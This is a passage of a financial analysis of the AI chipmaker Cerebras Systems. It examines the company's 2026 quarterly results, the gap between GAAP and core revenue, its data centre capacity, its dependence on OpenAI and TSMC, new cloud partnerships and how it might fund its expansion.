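Feldman expects revenue to triple in 2027, which would bring it to about $2.85 billion and the combined total for 2026 and 2027 to about $3.8 billion. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to recognise about 15% of its $24.6 billion backlog, or $3.7 billion, by the end of 2027. The two figures use slightly different definitions of revenue, but they are close enough to suggest that Cerebras could nearly reach its target by delivering orders placed before the Series H round. The main risk to the target is therefore late delivery rather than a lack of new customers.

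### Profit or loss in the third quarter

Press reports differed on whether Cerebras's third-quarter revenue beat analysts' estimate of $214.7 million. 24/7 Wall St. compared the estimate with GAAP revenue and reported a narrow miss, while Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, compared it with core revenue and reported a beat. Cerebras had given its own forecast in core revenue, so analysts were almost certainly predicting that measure, and the company beat their estimate.

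The two revenue figures differ by two adjustments:

- GAAP revenue = $210.8 million.
- Less pass-through revenue, which customers pay to cover data centre costs = about $16.3 million.
- Plus the charge for customers' warrants = $36.4 million.
- Core revenue = $230.9 million.

There were also two results per share or in total. The loss of 67 cents a share is the GAAP figure. Wheatley describes it as a loss before stock compensation, but it includes that cost. The profit is the core figure of $29.8 million, which 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) reported. They fit together as follows:

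| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Core net profit | +29.8 |
| Share-based pay | −155.1 |
| Warrant charge | −36.4 |
| Profit on pass-through revenue, at the second quarter's 3% margin | about +0.5 |
| GAAP net loss | about −161 |

Dividing $161 million by 67 cents gives about 241 million shares. This is plausible because Cerebras had about 223 million after the listing and has since issued more to employees and probably to OpenAI.

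Cerebras lost about $32 million on selling computing before interest and tax, a core operating margin of −14%. Its core profit of $29.8 million therefore depended on about $62 million from other sources, most of which was probably interest on the money it had raised. It held $8.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, that would earn $86 million a quarter, less roughly $20 million of interest on its debt. The profit will shrink as Cerebras spends the money on data centres.

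### Are the core figures fair?

Leaving out pass-through revenue is reasonable because Cerebras makes almost no profit on it. If Cerebras included it, its revenue would rise whenever a customer's building costs did, and its gross margin would look misleadingly low.

The warrant charge is harder to dismiss because the shares are in effect a discount, even if, as Cerebras points out, the timing of the charge depends partly on when customers take delivery. Taking the discount off core revenue changes the picture of growth in 2026:

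| Millions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Warrant charge | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core revenue after the warrant charge | 189.3 | 165.6 | 194.5 |

Core revenue grew 21% between the first and third quarters, but only 3% after deducting the warrant charge. Compared with the third quarter of 2025, which had no such charge, revenue grew 70% before the charge and about 43% after it.

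Hardware accounted for $28.0 million of the second-quarter charge, which is more than half of the total and about a third of core hardware revenue. Most of that $28.0 million probably relates to G42, because OpenAI rents computing rather than buying machines. After the charge and share-based pay, Cerebras's gross margin on hardware was only 2% that quarter, compared with a core margin of 39%.

More of these charges are on the way. The value of customer warrants that Cerebras has yet to deduct from revenue rose from $516 million in March to $1,128 million in June, even after the quarter's deduction:

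- Added in the quarter = $1,128.4 million − $516.1 million + $44.3 million = $656.6 million.
- OpenAI's shares for the $40 billion market value = 5,574,171 × $82.02 = $457.2 million.
- Remainder = $199.4 million, or about $120 for each share in G42's April warrant.

Cerebras first set a price range of $115 to $125 a share for the listing in early May, so $120 is a plausible value for a share in April. OpenAI had therefore very probably earned the shares tied to the $40 billion threshold by the end of June.

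Share-based pay is the largest item that core figures leave out. It was $377.0 million in the second quarter, but much of that was a one-off charge for awards from earlier years, which counted as an expense only once Cerebras listed, so it is a poor guide to future expense. The $155.1 million in the third quarter is more worrying, because it was three times the cost for the whole of 2025 and equal to 67% of core revenue. Some of it may also relate to old awards, which often cost more in their early years under the accounting rules.

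Cerebras excludes the cost of employees' share awards from its core figures mainly because it involves no cash and many competitors do the same. This makes the figures useful for comparing companies but omits a real cost, since employees would want higher salaries if they received no shares. The listing also required Cerebras to pay $416 million in tax when employees' awards turned into shares. In return, it normally gave those employees fewer shares.

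Core results are a fair guide to how much computing Cerebras is delivering and what it costs to run, but they don't reliably show what is left for shareholders. The GAAP loss shows that more accurately in the third quarter, though not in the second.

### Why data centres cost money before they earn it

Cerebras can increase production of its machines faster than it can find buildings with enough power to run them. It can add assembly lines in months, but a large data centre needs a site, a grid connection, transformers and cooling, and any one of them can hold up the rest. The usual order of events is bad for margins:

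1. Cerebras signs a lease, often long before the building is ready.
2. The landlord hands over the space, and Cerebras starts to record rent as a cost.
3. Cerebras installs and tests the machines, power equipment and network.
4. The customer accepts the computing and starts paying for it.

Suppose a hypothetical data centre costs $3 million a month to rent and run, and earns $10 million a month once it is working. In a full year of operation it earns $120 million and costs $36 million, a margin of 70%. If installation takes the first four months, revenue falls to $80 million but the cost stays the same, so the margin falls to 55%. A company that keeps opening new sites always has some that are still being installed.

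The same thing seems to have happened at Cerebras between the first and second quarters. Core cloud revenue rose by $47.9 million, from $79.8 million to $127.7 million, while the direct costs of providing cloud services rose by $36.8 million. Each extra dollar of sales therefore came with 77 cents of extra cost, and the core margin on cloud services fell from 53% to 42%. Some of the new costs were probably for space that had only just begun to generate revenue, so the margin could recover if Cerebras opened sites more slowly.

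Cerebras's lease liabilities rose from $262 million at the end of 2025 to $569 million in June. Those figures generally exclude leases that have not started. The company's property and equipment more than doubled over the same six months, to $987 million.

证券时报 reported that the margin on cloud services improved greatly in the third quarter from a year earlier, while the hardware margin came under pressure. The overall core gross margin was probably between 34% and 41%, depending on how much of the share-based pay went to staff who run the cloud service and build the machines.

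### How much capacity is working

In August, Cerebras reported more than 600 megawatts of data centre capacity, including sites that landlords had promised to deliver by the end of 2027. It did not publish how much was already in operation. By November the total had risen to 700 megawatts.

Cloud revenue gives a rough idea of how much was working. OpenAI agreed to pay about $20 billion for 750 megawatts, with each tranche running for three or four years:

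- Price per megawatt = $20 billion ÷ 750 = $26.7 million.
- Price per megawatt per year = $6.7 million to $8.9 million.
- Third-quarter core cloud revenue at a yearly rate = about $145 million × 4 = $580 million.
- Paid capacity = $580 million ÷ $6.7 to $8.9 million = 65 to 87 megawatts.

The actual amount could be lower if smaller customers pay more than OpenAI, or higher if some machines were running but not yet earning. Still, Cerebras was probably being paid for well under 100 of its 700 megawatts.

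The 2027 revenue target requires much more capacity. If hardware sales stay near this year's level, cloud revenue would have to reach about $2.5 billion, which at the same prices means an average of 280 to 370 megawatts of paid capacity during the year. If Cerebras started 2027 with 100 megawatts working and added 50 a month until it reached 700, the average would be 400 megawatts, enough to meet the target. But if that schedule slipped by three months, the average would fall to about 270 megawatts, too little to meet it.

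### Factories and TSMC

Cerebras planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, with new lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It did not give a starting figure, so the number of machines it planned to make is unknown. Filling 700 megawatts of data centre capacity would take up to 28,000 CS-3 machines, each with one wafer. The next model, the CS-4, was approaching full production in November.

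Cerebras's wafers come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Cerebras said in August that it had secured the supply it needed for continued growth. It has an advantage over Nvidia and AMD in securing supply because its chip doesn't use three scarce things they have to compete for: high-bandwidth memory; 3-nanometre production, TSMC's most advanced process in wide use; and CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processors to that memory.

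That makes a shortage of chips less likely, but Cerebras is still just as dependent on TSMC. Chip designers adapt a design to one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another takes years. The move would be especially hard for Cerebras because its method of wiring a whole wafer together is part of the manufacturing. Even with extra assembly lines, an earthquake in Taiwan, a conflict with China or a decision by TSMC to favour bigger customers could stop Cerebras's growth.

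### Progress against the OpenAI schedule

Cerebras is due to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2028, which at an even pace would mean 250 megawatts by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, it was probably earning money on fewer than 90 megawatts across all its customers, and it has delivered some of OpenAI's computing late. The exact delivery dates are not public, and large deliveries may be due towards the end of the period, so these figures alone don't show how far behind schedule Cerebras is.

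The full 700 megawatts of data centre capacity expected by the end of 2027 would not quite cover OpenAI's order, and Cerebras also has to serve its other cloud customers, so it needs to find more space for 2028.

Deliveries appear to be growing. Finance chief Robert Komin told analysts in August that most of the growth in core revenue came from the cloud business, driven by larger deployments for OpenAI and more use by other customers. Cerebras's loan from OpenAI also seems to have begun shrinking. Cerebras owed $983 million in March and $918 million in June, even though about $20 million of interest had built up in between. Its cash flow statement shows no cash repayment, so it probably repaid about $84 million in computing or credit towards computing, as the contract allows. Such repayments show that OpenAI is taking the computing, but they bring in no new cash.

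### AWS, AMD, Oracle and Microsoft

Between the Series H round and November 2026, Cerebras made agreements with three large cloud companies and with the chipmaker AMD.

| Partner | What the agreement covers | Expected start | What is known about its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fast inference through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models | First quarter of 2027 | Not in the backlog in August |
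| AMD | AMD's GPUs read the prompt and Cerebras's chips write the answer | Fourth quarter of 2026 | A joint system, with no purchase by AMD announced |
| Oracle | Cerebras inference as part of Oracle's cloud | 2027 | No price announced |
| Microsoft | A cloud agreement with few published details | First quarter of 2027 | No price or capacity announced |

The AWS partnership began in March. It could give Cerebras access to many businesses that already buy computing from Amazon and would not sign a separate contract with a small supplier.

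The agreement with AMD is mainly technical. According to 杨, Feldman told analysts that the combined system's higher output would mean more revenue from each Cerebras machine. Managers also hope to sell to companies that already own GPUs and could keep using them to process prompts. That would be a larger market than companies willing to replace their equipment, but customers would first need to see the two kinds of machine work well together outside a test.

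Microsoft could be the most important of the newer customers because it buys so much computing. Feldman said in November that Cerebras and Microsoft had signed a deal about a month earlier. Cerebras described a deal with one of the three largest cloud providers, almost certainly Microsoft, and promised more details in 2027. It also reported sales to two other very large cloud companies. Without knowing the prices or any minimum purchases, it is impossible to tell whether Microsoft is planning a major service or a trial.

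Partnerships like these could ease the shortage of space if the cloud companies put the machines in their own data centres. Direct hardware sales also ease it. Wheatley reports that Feldman sees an opportunity in hardware sales because GPU buyers face long waits and higher prices, but there is little sign of it so far, as hardware sales have fallen in 2026.

Cerebras has also been adding smaller customers. In the second quarter it signed six deals worth more than $30 million each, according to 杨, and announced cloud agreements with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable. The six deals would bring in at least $180 million, less than 1% of Cerebras's backlog.

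### How much still depends on OpenAI

The backlog rose from $25.4 billion in June to $26.1 billion in September. Wheatley writes that such a small increase does little to settle concerns about the size of the new deals. The increase is a reasonable cause for concern about the AWS deal, which was signed in March, but not about the Microsoft deal, which was signed in October and so cannot be in the September figure. Oracle's contract may also have come too late to be included.

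Backlog also excludes some demand, because it includes only work that customers have committed to buy. If AWS pays Cerebras according to how much AWS's customers use, those sales will never appear in the backlog. AWS could also stop buying under that arrangement without breaking a commitment.

Feldman said that a significant part of the backlog came from OpenAI without giving a percentage. The contract's price allows an estimate:

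- OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 = $20 billion ÷ $24.6 billion = 81%.
- Share in September if all growth came from others = $20 billion ÷ $26.1 billion = 77%.

Deducting the likely cost of OpenAI's warrant would lower these shares to about 75% and 71%. Subtracting the computing already delivered to OpenAI would lower the September share slightly more. But some of the $1.5 billion increase may have come from OpenAI. Cerebras had excluded the data centre costs for 500 of OpenAI's 750 megawatts from its backlog until it could estimate them, and adding them would raise the total without any new customer.

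OpenAI still accounted for roughly three-quarters of the backlog, probably only a few percentage points less than at the time of the Series H round. Cerebras's managers expect OpenAI's share of revenue to decline gradually, but it will probably rise first. OpenAI contributed little revenue in 2025, when customers in Abu Dhabi provided 86%, and Cerebras has yet to deliver most of the computing OpenAI ordered.

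Investors seem to see Cerebras similarly. Prior (2026) wrote on 5 December, in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, that a single customer relationship was moving the shares more than any major technology partnership announced that month.

### Paying for the expansion

Cerebras had $8.6 billion at the end of June, including $685 million of restricted cash, and could borrow another $850 million under an April credit agreement with a group of banks. In the second quarter it spent $417 million on property and equipment, more than three times as much as in the first, and its operations used another $60 million. At that rate the money would last more than four years, but Cerebras will have to spend much faster to open hundreds of megawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2027.

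The OpenAI contract gives a rough idea of the total cost. If Cerebras earns a gross margin of 40% on it, close to the core margin in the second quarter:

- Cost of 750 megawatts over the contract = 60% × $20 billion = $12 billion, or $16 million a megawatt.
- Cost of 700 megawatts = 700 × $16 million = $11.2 billion.

This includes rent and electricity, which Cerebras will pay over several years, partly from customers' payments. The money from the listing could therefore probably cover most of the machines for the first 700 megawatts, but it would not cover the 1,250 megawatts that OpenAI has an option to buy, which would cost about $20 billion on the same assumptions.

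Feldman said in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options. At the end of that month its shares traded at about $100, so raising $1 billion would take 10 million new shares, or 4% of the company, almost twice as many as at the listing price. Borrowing would avoid that dilution, but lenders would want to know who will pay for the computing, and OpenAI will pay for most of it.
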